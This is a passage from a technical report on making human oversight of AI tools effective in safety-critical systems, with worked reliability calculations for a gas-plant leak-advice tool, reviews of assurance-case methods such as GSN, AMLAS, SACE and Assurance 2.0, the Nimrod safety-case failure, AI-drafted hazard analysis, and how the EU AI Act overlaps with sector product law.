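Anything above 0.1 gets no credit, so by this method a person who has to watch an AI system closely for an hour would not count. A misleading display is probably the nearest equivalent to wrong AI advice. The multipliers are partly the consultants' own, and the paper labels the baseline a yearly rate but uses it as a probability per demand, so the results are best used to compare conditions.

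Chambers reports that the human error figures companies submitted to HSE often came from unsuitable sources, and that the companies had rarely analysed the task itself. Too much attention to the number can also distract engineers from preventing the error. Chambers notes that it is difficult to establish that operators stay as reliable as the original estimate. An operator's skill has no failure rate comparable to that of equipment, whose average PFD is roughly the rate of undetected dangerous failures times half the interval between tests. For example, a shutdown system with 0.01 such failures a year and an annual test has a PFD of 0.005.

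### The gas-leak tool in numbers

The AI tool in the gas plant advises an operator whether an alarm is a real leak or a detector fault. Suppose the plant now adds an automatic shutdown with a PFD of 0.005. The operator's alarm and button have their own detectors and valves, and the leak develops slowly enough for the operator to respond. The figures below are illustrative.

Dangerous leaks occur 0.1 times a year, and the target is no more than 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. Without the tool, the operator's layer fails in 0.1 of demands. An accident requires both layers to fail, so the expected frequency is

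0.1 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year,

which is half the target.

Suppose that with the tool, the operator's layer fails in only 0.05 of demands when the advice is right, but in 0.9 when it is wrong. If the tool is wrong in a fraction *e* of real leaks, the layer fails with probability

*q* = 0.05 × (1 − *e*) + 0.9 × *e* = 0.05 + 0.85*e*.

| Case | Operator's layer fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
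| No operator, automatic shutdown only | Always | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Operator without the tool | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tool wrong in 5.9% of leaks | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tool wrong in 17.6% of leaks | 0.2 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Tool wrong in 20% of leaks | 0.22 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The tool makes the plant safer only if it is wrong in fewer than about 5.9% of leaks. Between 5.9% and 17.6%, the plant still meets its target but would be safer without the tool. An assessor who looks only at the target would not notice this. At a 20% error rate, the plant misses the target, and the operator and tool together fail more often (0.22) than the operator alone (0.1) or the tool alone (0.2).

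These percentages refer to real leaks, which can be a small share of all alarms. If 1,000 alarms include ten real leaks, and the tool misses two of them but classifies every other alarm correctly, its overall accuracy is 99.8%, but its error rate for this calculation is 20%.

The limit on operator credit makes the result even less favourable. The 0.05 for correct advice is below 0.1, so the plant could claim it only after a SIL 1 assessment that included the tool and the operator. Under the simple rule, the figure for correct advice stays at 0.1 and *q* becomes 0.1 + 0.8*e*, so the tool can never improve the calculated risk, however accurate it is.

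### A fault that reaches both layers

Now suppose the automatic shutdown and the AI tool share a sensor, and that in 1% of leaks a fault in this sensor both disables the shutdown and misleads the tool. In those cases, the only safeguard left is an operator who has received wrong advice. The expected frequency becomes

0.1 × (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.005 × 0.22) ≈ 10⁻³ a year,

or ten times the target. The shared fault accounts for almost nine-tenths of this.

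An analyst who knows the failure rates of both the shutdown and the tool could still underestimate the risk. Including the sensor fault, the shutdown fails in about 1.5% of leaks and the tool is wrong in 20.8%. Multiplying these rates as if the failures were independent gives about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, only a third of the true figure.

A better AI model would barely help. Even if the tool made mistakes only when the sensor failed, the frequency would still be about 9 × 10⁻⁴. Sending the operator separate detector readings, the remedy drawn from barrier management, works better. If these readings kept the operator's failure probability at 0.1 during a sensor fault, the frequency would fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Meeting the target would still require a tool that makes fewer mistakes, plus either less frequent sensor faults or a separate sensor for the shutdown. A separate sensor alone would only bring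 the frequency back to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

### Measuring the response to wrong advice

The most important number in the example is 0.9, the chance that the operator's layer fails when the advice is wrong. At a 20% error rate, that chance would have to fall to 0.3 for the tool to do no harm. That means operators would have to reject about 70% of the tool's wrong advice and still shut the plant down in time.

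Alarm drills show that trained people can respond reliably to a problem they know about. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills on 12 kinds of alarm at three companies in the USA, Canada and Malaysia. In each drill, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody failed.

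If the drills are comparable, 98 successes in a row put the failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. But each alarm had only 5 to 12 drills, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The case for a PFD of 0.1 therefore depends on pooling the results, which the three sites considered reasonable because their operators performed similarly on every alarm.

The drills did not test whether operators would notice the alarm, because they read about it on the card. For the same reason, the drills provide no evidence about how an operator would respond if the screen showed "detector fault" during a leak. Testing that would require the simulator test described earlier, in which the tool gives wrong advice during a leak. About 29 successes without a failure would support a failure rate below 0.1, and about 300 would support one below 0.01.

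Gaube and colleagues cite research from 2021 to 2025 as evidence that overseers can miss inaccurate AI output or fail to intervene effectively. Some of this work also found that oversight can introduce errors and biases. Ringstad and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Vaccaro and others, ask what a human-AI team should be compared with. A simulator trial could answer this question for one plant by testing the operator alone, the tool alone and both together on the same leaks.

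### How much a driver counts for

The car standard ISO 26262 credits people differently. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the driving situation occurs) and controllability (how well the driver or others involved can avoid harm by reacting in time). The three ratings determine the required integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D. Below ASIL A, ordinary quality management is enough.

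| Class | Description | Share who can avoid harm | ASIL at the highest severity and exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Not given | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more (implied) | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

The C2 figure comes from the standard's 2011 edition, as quoted in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. The C1 figure follows from the standard's statement that neighbouring classes differ by an order of magnitude. C2 means that 90% or more of drivers or other road users are "usually able to avoid harm", but the article points out that the standard does not define which drivers it means or how often "usually" is. C2 looks like the factor of ten for plant operators, but it describes a share of people rather than the share of demands that a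 PFD describes.

An attentive driver can lower a hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) by two levels. The US road safety agency NHTSA analysed five hazards of automated lane centring. The analysis included cars at automation Level 2, where the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The analysts rated four of the hazards ASIL B when they assumed an engaged driver, and ASIL D when they assumed an inattentive driver with the same steering system. They rated the fifth hazard, excessive steering, ASIL D in both cases.

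The agency had reason to consider inattentive drivers, because people had reportedly misused Level 2 systems. It cites one study in which disengaged drivers started steering about 0.7 seconds after an alert, and others in which drivers took about ten seconds to return their attention to the road.

How well people control a fault also depends on what kind of reaction it needs. Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising over ASILs*, describe tests by a maker of in-wheel electric motors for cars. A fault in one motor pulls the car to one side, much like a gust of wind. In 89 test runs, drivers corrected the steering within about half a second, fast enough for a reflex. Emergency braking is much less consistent, and reported reaction times range from 0.32 to more than 4 seconds. Ellims and Monkhouse conclude that after the first half-second, no one can be sure what a driver will do. Rejecting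 a plausible but wrong recommendation takes conscious thought, so reflex tests provide little evidence of how well an overseer will do it.

In a car without a driver, controllability in this sense no longer applies, so NHTSA assigned the worst class, C3, at automation Levels 4 and 5. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead measuring how reliably the car's fallback system reaches a safe state before a fault becomes dangerous. It compares the fallback as designed with what the fallback can achieve in a given scene, since the hard shoulder where a car is supposed to stop may be blocked. The same comparison would be useful for human overseers, whose formal authority may differ from what they can do alone on a night shift.

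### A formula for automation and harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a general model of how oversight affects risk. Their formula for the expected loss per decision is

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

P(F) is the probability that the AI system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. The middle term represents oversight. If a wrong output always causes harm when carried out, this term equals the probability that nobody stops it first, which a company could measure in tests.

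In one example, a bank's AI system processes 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each failure that causes harm loses the bank an average of $50,000. With little human review, 85% of failures cause harm, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. Extensive review reduces the share to 15% and the expected loss to $225,000. Even if that review costs $100,000 a month, the bank is $950,000 a month better off.

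The example depends heavily on assuming that reviewers catch 85% of failures. Srivastava and Sah assume all of these figures and leave empirical testing to future work. They also estimate that the trading firm Knight Capital had a 98% chance of a failure when it deployed faulty software in 2012. They calculate this by treating the firm's actual loss of $440 million as its expected loss, but a single accident cannot support such an estimate.

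The automation scale also has problems. A system's overall score, from 0 to 1, is the highest of three scores: who decides, how hard the system is to override, and how slowly people detect failures. A system that decides by itself scores 1 on the first, so a better stop button would not change its overall score. The paper's own examples do not follow this rule. Knight Capital's fully automatic trading, for instance, gets 0.9 rather than 1.

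The model also assumes that harm occurs only when the AI system fails. It would therefore leave out the cases in the gas plant where the operator's layer sometimes fails even when the advice is right, which make up 0.04 of the 0.22, or about 18%. The model is still useful for a mapping because it separates the accuracy of the AI system from the chance that someone stops a wrong output, and a company needs evidence for each.

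### Where time and information suffice

The operator is worth keeping despite the limits on credit. In the gas-leak example, the automatic shutdown alone would allow 5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, five times the target. An unaided operator cuts this by a factor of ten. Even an operator whose tool is wrong in 20% of leaks cuts it by a factor of about 4.5, as long as the two layers share no faults.

People can also recognise false alarms and prevent needless shutdowns, which is one reason Bridges and colleagues favour using operators as a layer of protection. They cite older data on nuclear control rooms suggesting that a worker has a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly in ten minutes and a 99% chance in 40 minutes. Human oversight therefore suits slow problems, such as a rising tank level, much better than sudden ones, such as a fast gas leak or a car leaving its lane.

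Good procedures can make the operator's task easier. For example, the plant could require a shutdown whenever two separate detectors show gas above the limit, whatever the AI tool recommends. Operators could practise this in drills and would not have to work out why the tool was wrong. If the rule cut the probability of failure under wrong advice from 0.9 to 0.1, the operator's layer would fail in 6% of demands, even with a tool that was wrong in 20% of leaks. The accident frequency would then be 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, lower than without the tool.

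## What does an assurance case add to a clause-by-clause match?

The gas plant now has a SIL 2 shutdown button, alarm drills and a rule for when to shut down. A mapping table can list each of these next to Article 14, but it doesn't explain why they would together make oversight effective. An assurance case supplies that reasoning. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Several industries already use them. The US Food and Drug Administration requests them from makers of infusion pumps, and ISO 26262 recommends them for cars, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

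### Claims, evidence and missing support

Many engineers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six main elements, and the gas plant could use all six.

| Element | What it contains | Example from the gas plant |
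|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The operator can shut the plant down against the AI tool's advice |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a claim to smaller claims | Consider each step from the alarm to the closed valve |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Proof-test records for the shutdown function |
| Context | Information that limits or explains a claim | Leaks that take at least ten minutes to become dangerous |
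| Assumption | A statement accepted without support | Leaks in the simulator resemble real ones |
| Justification | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | An industry guideline recommends SIL 2 for manual shutdown |

The arrows connecting the elements may not form a loop, so a claim cannot support itself, even indirectly. A context applies to everything beneath the claim it belongs to. If the claim is about slow leaks, a test with fast leaks does not support that claim. A small hollow diamond under a claim means the author has left it undeveloped.

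This structure can include both a general principle and a sector requirement. "The overseer can intervene" becomes the top claim. The sector standard's tests and records go lower down, as evidence for some of the smaller claims. Any claim the standard does not cover is marked with a diamond and has nothing beneath it.

The earlier crosswalk for the gas-leak tool also listed this gap, "recognising wrong advice and acting in time", but as one open row out of four, and someone reading a table may simply count the filled cells. In an assurance case, the top claim depends on that step, so more evidence about the button cannot make up for the gap.

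A diagram can prompt useful disagreement about a safety argument, as an example in the GSN standard shows. The example assigns SIL 4 to a primary protection system and SIL 2 to a secondary one, and a reader could reasonably ask whether anyone has shown that these levels suit the hazards. The working group stresses that drawing an argument does not make it true.

### AMLAS: from a system hazard to a model requirement

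Two methods from York give developers ready-made argument templates for AI. One of them, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), covers a single machine-learning component. The developer fills in a template at the end of each of its six stages.

| Stage | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet |
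| 2. Requirements | Translate them into properties that someone can measure in a model |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data for training and testing |
| 4. Learning | Create and test a model, and justify the choices made |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on inputs that were not in the training data |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model in the system and test it there |

The second stage of AMLAS turns a safety requirement into one that can be measured on the model, and a mapping has to do the same for an overseer. In the AMLAS example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position. The model must therefore draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. An assessor can measure whether the model meets this limit, and can also ask why it is 10% and not 20%, because the translation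 is itself a claim that needs support.

Human oversight comes in at the first stage, when the developer sets the component's requirements. These should account for any person who checks the model's output or takes over when it fails, and for problems such as automation bias. AMLAS gives the example of a cancer-screening tool whose acceptable error rates depend on how much people check its output.

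Suppose that screening may miss no more than 1% of tumours. If a clinician catches 80% of the tool's misses, the tool itself may miss 5%. If the clinician catches only half, the limit is 2%. An optimistic claim about the overseer therefore lowers the standard for the model, which can then pass every later stage.

AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as given. The template records this assumption, which the safety case for the whole system has to support. Without that support, a developer could complete all six stages even if the hazard analysis was faulty.

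Applying AMLAS takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports that the process produced 34 separate pieces of evidence. The method is also limited in scope. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), its developers explain that they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, rather than large language models.

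The worked example of a road-sign detector shows why the setting matters even for a classifier. The detector might correctly read a sign meant for cars leaving a motorway but misjudge where the sign is, and the car might then stop abruptly on the main carriageway. This would count as a success if the detector were scored only on reading signs correctly.

### SACE: the whole system in its surroundings

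Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, cover the system around such a component. The current version, from July 2026, has eight stages. A robot that delivers parcels around an office, one of the examples in the guidance, would go through them roughly as follows:

1. **Operating context:** The developer defines what the robot does by itself, where it works and what situations it will meet. The description has to include what the walls are made of, because some sensors cannot detect glass.
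2. **Hazardous scenarios:** Analysts look for situations in which one of the robot's decisions could hurt someone.
3. **Safe operating concept:** The developer sets rules for safe operation, such as a speed limit near people.
4. **Safety requirements:** Engineers divide these rules into requirements for the sensors, brakes and other parts.
5. **Design:** They show that the design can meet the requirements.
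6. **Hazardous failures:** They look for new dangers that the design itself has introduced.
7. **Operation outside the context:** They plan for the robot leaving the conditions it was designed for.
8. **Verification:** They collect evidence from tests, simulation or mathematical proof.

SACE splits its top claim, that the system is safe enough throughout its life, into one claim about operation inside the approved conditions and another about operation outside them. Oversight often matters most for the second claim, because a common plan is to hand control to a person when the system leaves those conditions.

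SACE distinguishes four states, depending on whether the system is inside or outside its conditions and whether it is running autonomously. Of the 12 possible transitions between them, two should never happen, because in both the system starts running autonomously while outside its conditions. Most transitions to human control should be safe, but some are safe only if the person takes over in time. The guidance cites an experiment in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car. At 100 km/h, the car would travel almost a kilometre in that time.

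SACE relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe", applies to one system at a time, and covers only the work done before the system goes into use. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) adds that SACE encourages testing in simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it. The paper presents a program for this testing that runs on a laptop. One language model writes unusual scenarios for a robot, a second criticises them, and a simulator shows whether the robot can handle them. The results can serve as evidence for stages 2, 7 and 8 of SACE.

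### Assurance 2.0 and recorded doubts

AMLAS and SACE mainly help developers build support for a claim. In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, developers also look for reasons why the claim might be false. They write these reasons into the argument as "defeaters" and must either answer each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, explain that Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step in an argument:

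| Step | What it does | Example from the gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes an abstract claim specific | "Effective" becomes "in time in at least 90% of leaks" |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | "The operator can see the readings" becomes "the readings are on the main screen" |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into smaller ones | Alarm, operator and equipment |
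| Calculation | Supports a claim with arithmetic | Multiplying the three success rates |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to a test or record | A simulator trial |

A side claim can state why a step is valid, for example that the three success rates are independent, so the plant may multiply them. In a mapping, concretion deserves the most scrutiny because it is the step where someone decides what a general principle means in this plant.

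Chen and colleagues were concerned that Assurance 2.0 offers no standard way to check that an argument covers everything. In their framework, they divide the development of a self-driving car into setting requirements, testing, and the period after deployment. They then split each phase into steps and examine each step under six headings from factory quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Under "man" in the last phase, for instance, a company might ask whether the people who monitor its cars have had enough training.

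The grid makes it harder to forget a whole category, such as the people involved. But a team can write something under every heading and still miss a hazard, just as the gas plant could after filling in every row of its crosswalk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Assurance 2.0 also has unsolved problems with measuring confidence, managing leftover doubts and countering confirmation bias.

### A worked argument for the gas-leak tool

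Suppose the plant wants to claim that its operators intervene effectively when the AI tool wrongly blames a leak on a faulty detector. A short argument for this claim could have ten nodes, though that number is only illustrative.

| Node | Role | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Top claim | Operators intervene effectively: in at least 90% of leaks that the tool blames on a detector, the gas stops flowing before it becomes dangerous |
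| C1 | Context of G1 | Leaks that leave the operator at least ten minutes; current version of the tool |
| S1 | Strategy for G1 | Show how often each part of the response works, and multiply the results |
| A1 | Assumption of S1 | The alarm path, the operator and the equipment fail independently |
| G2 | Claim under S1 | The alarm and separate detector readings reach the operator in at least 99% of leaks |
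| Sn1 | Evidence for G2 | Tests of the separate path with the tool switched off |
| G3 | Claim under S1 | Operators reject the wrong advice and push the button in time in at least 92% of cases |
| Sn2 | Evidence for G3 | A trial of 36 simulated leaks with wrong advice, all shut down in time |
| G4 | Claim under S1 | Pushing the button closes the valves in at least 99.5% of cases |
| Sn3 | Evidence for G4 | SIL 2 records for the manual shutdown function, with a PFD of 0.005 |

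G1 comes from Article 14 and Sn3 from the sector standard, but the 92% in G3 comes from the calculation. If operators succeeded in only 90% of cases, the whole response would work in 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.995 ≈ 88.7% of cases, so the top claim would fail even though each part might look acceptable. If operators succeeded in 92%, it would work in about 90.6%. Observing 36 successes without a failure is just enough to support the 92% figure with 95% confidence.

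Someone who wants to find fault with this argument could add two defeaters.

The first, D1, is the objection that the operators in the trial were expecting wrong advice. If the tool was wrong in every simulated leak, they would soon have learned to ignore it. In the real control room, it might be right for months before its first serious mistake. To answer D1, the plant could spread the test leaks over many ordinary training sessions in which the tool is usually right, and include operators who have relied on it for at least a year. If the operators then accept the wrong advice too often, D1 stands and G3 is false. The plant would have to change the procedure, automate the shutdown or withdraw the claim.

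D2 challenges the link between Sn3 and G4, because the SIL 2 records for the button do not cover the valves. Valve test records would resolve this, but the calculation would then have to include valve failures. If the valves fail in 1% of demands, the whole response works in only 89.7% of cases, and G1 is not met. To meet it, operators would have to succeed in about 93% of cases, and showing that takes 42 trials without a failure instead of 36. A crosswalk that paired "override" with "SIL 2" would not have shown that the records omit the valves, or that including them increases the number of operator trials needed.

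SACE's advice on handovers suggests more defeaters. Operators may lose skills they rarely use, or be unsure who has the authority to act. They may also override a system that was behaving safely. G1 does not cover this, so needless shutdowns require a separate claim. A1 can also be challenged if the alarm and the tool share a sensor.

### Nimrod: a completed safety case for an unsafe aircraft

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft type had a safety case, completed shortly before the accident. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not helped prevent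 the accident.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in a speech to nuclear engineers titled *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the entire Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The operators and engineers at the fleet's home base took no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated when officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session.

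In GSN, each of those open risks would have been a claim with a diamond under it to show that support is missing. The notation cannot stop anyone from approving the top claim while those gaps remain.

### The case against assurance cases, and the replies

One objection is that authors write assurance cases to persuade, starting from the conclusion that the system is safe and working backwards. In his speech, Haddon-Cave warns that GSN can encourage this, and describes diagrams several yards long whose complexity gave false comfort. He also recommends an article by Tim Kelly of York, whose doctoral thesis set out a method for building GSN arguments. Kelly's list of traps includes the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a known fault because a redesign would cost too much.

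Authors may also choose evidence to fit their claims. The 2018 study of practitioners lists confirmation bias among the published criticisms, along with a lack of guidance on building effective arguments. This bias could easily affect the gas plant's case. The 98 successful alarm drills that Bridges and colleagues reported would look like excellent support for G3, and an author might look no further, even though none of the drills involved wrong advice.

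Critics also say that assurance cases capture confidence and uncertainty poorly. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of ten claims, all of which must be true. If the doubts are independent, the assessor should be about 60% sure of the conclusion. If the doubts all come from one source, such as an unreliable simulator, the figure could be as high as 95%. Nobody can measure how far the doubts overlap, and neither figure includes the chance that the argument has left out a hazard. For a mapping, it is safer to report the measured rates behind each claim, such as 36 successes in 36 trials, than a single confidence score for the whole argument.

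Defenders reply that these are faults in how people use the method. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" if properly used, and the review found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. That is a judgement about what would have happened, but the open entry for the fatal risk makes it plausible. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* quotes NASA researchers who consider an assurance case the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems.

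The review recommended keeping safety cases but changing their purpose. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the armed services write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid similarly advised arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe". The UK government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* statement (2009).

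GSN also changed in Version 3, which added symbols for challenging any part of an argument and for crossing out a part that a challenge has defeated. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) links this change to Haddon-Cave's criticisms about bias.

These replies are persuasive about the method but less so about the people who use it. Witnesses at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began reporting in 2001, had already raised many of the complaints later made about the Nimrod case. They described bureaucratic documents, outside consultants, and audits that followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. A new symbol for challenges will help only if the plant gives someone the time, the knowledge and a reason to use it. Whoever wrote the argument is usually the wrong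 person for this, and a night-shift operator may be a better choice.

### When AI drafts the hazard analysis

Most safety arguments depend on the claim that the analysts have found all the important hazards, which nobody can fully verify before the system goes into use. Engineers increasingly ask language models to draft the analysis and have a person check it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that this can narrow what the person thinks of, even if everything in the draft is correct. It describes four mechanisms and gives each an illustrative value for the share of human ability that remains.

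| Mechanism | Effect on the reviewer | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Thinks mainly of hazards that resemble those in the draft | 0.8 |
| Attention | Spends most of the time checking the draft, and little looking for omissions | 0.3 |
| Confidence | Drops some hazards because the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | Gets less time because the draft was ready so quickly | 0.6 |

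Siddique multiplies these shares, which leaves about 10%. A reviewer who would find 85% of hazards alone therefore finds only 8.6% of those the AI missed. If the AI finds 65%, the expected total is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68.

The two together find 68% of the hazards, compared with 85% for the person alone. The paper calculates the same figure for three other ways of working:

| Way of working | Hazards found |
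|---|---|
| The AI drafts and one person reviews | 68% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| People do the analysis, and the AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| A person does the analysis first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These numbers do not measure real teams. Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured the four shares in safety engineering and calls for controlled studies. The closest evidence in the paper is a field experiment with 758 management consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

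The comparison is also uneven because it sets one reviewer against three separate analysts. The first arrangement would reach 73% with three reviewers, and the second would drop to 84% with one analyst, just below the figure for a person working without AI. The 90% for the last arrangement leaves out time pressure, although the paper says time pressure applies there too. If the analyst had only 85% of the usual time, the result would be about 81%.

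Siddique concludes that a tool's effect depends entirely on how people use it, not on how capable it is. The paper's own formula contradicts this. If the AI found 90% of hazards by itself, a draft with one reviewer would reach 91%, better than the person alone. By that formula, the break-even point is about 84%, not the 74% the paper gives. Some of the studies it cites tested much older models. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA analysis. A current model could be above the break-even point for some tasks, but this would be hard to know because scoring the AI requires a complete list of hazards, and Siddique argues convincingly that no such list exists before a system goes into use.

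The paper's practical advice does not depend on the exact numbers. Two hazard tables can look identical even if experts worked out one themselves and only edited an AI draft for the other. Siddique therefore suggests that assessors ask how people and AI divided the work and where each entry came from. At the gas plant, operators and safety engineers could list every way they think a shutdown could fail before seeing an AI-generated list, then use the AI to look for gaps, and record the origin of each entry in the assurance case.

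The plant could also test its reviewers directly by removing several hazards its engineers already know about from an AI draft and counting how many the reviewers put back. If a similar group working without the draft finds many more, the draft is narrowing what the reviewers consider.

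## Which rules govern when general AI law and sector law overlap?

The evidence in an assurance case has to satisfy a particular law, and a product that contains AI often falls under two. A lift has to comply with EU lift legislation, and if a neural network decides when the doors may close, the AI Act can apply as well. The manufacturer then needs to know which duties come from which law and who will check them.

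### How the AI Act reaches a product

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Those laws must also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product, meaning that an independent body checks it before it goes on sale.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

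The provider determines the intended purpose, whereas in functional safety a hazard analysis determines the safety functions. The two can diverge, as with the hydrogen tool described earlier. Its developers could present it as a way to avoid costly shutdowns, which sounds like performance optimisation, but it would still be a safety component if a wrong forecast could endanger the crew, for example by delaying a manual shutdown. Whether a wrong forecast could do so is close to the question that separates level C from level D in TR 5469, so one analysis of how the tool affects operators could serve both documents.

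Which rules then apply depends on where the product's law appears in Annex I. The gas plant in the earlier examples isn't a product, but its tool could be high-risk under Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives safety components in critical infrastructure as an example of a high-risk use.

| Route | Examples | How the AI Act applies | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
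| Annex I, Section A | Medical devices, lifts, toys, pressure equipment | Directly, alongside the sector law | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B | Aircraft, cars, trains and, since July 2026, machinery | Mainly through requirements added to the sector law | Depends on the sector law; for machinery, by 2 August 2028 |
| Annex III | Safety components in gas supply, recruitment tools | Directly | 2 December 2027 |

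### One assessment for two laws

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a Section A manufacturer follows the approval procedure in its sector's law, and that single assessment also covers the Act's requirements. Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) allow it to build the AI duties into its existing risk and quality management systems. For instance, a medical device company can add the risk of unrepresentative training data to its existing risk file instead of starting another one.

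Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed the relevant harmonised standards, which are European standards written to support a law. Manufacturers keep this option when a product has an AI safety component, but only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements, from risk management to human oversight and cybersecurity. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor.

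There could also be too few assessors. Bodies that already assess Section A products may check the AI requirements too, if their existing approval covered certain conditions, including competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules start. Each designation will specify product categories and types of AI technology, so approval to assess lifts won't by itself cover a lift with an image classifier.

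### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Parliament voted on the regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council voted on 29 June. The *Official Journal* dates the regulation 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research page updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date, which matches none of these steps.

The most visible change is that the high-risk rules now start 16 months later than planned for Annex III and 12 months later for Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. If a supplier sells one copy of a gas-leak tool before December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies of that model afterwards. A plant that buys one in 2029 could therefore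 have an AI tool that its provider never had to design for Article 14. A mapping should record when each model first went on sale and what has changed since. Disputes could easily arise over whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit a particular AI Act duty for products covered by a Section A law if that law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. It must do so through delegated acts adopted by 2 August 2027, according to the published regulation, although EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), which reports the Council's June announcement, calls them implementing acts. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. An act adopted on the last permitted day might therefore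 not be certain until February 2028, half a year before manufacturers have to comply.

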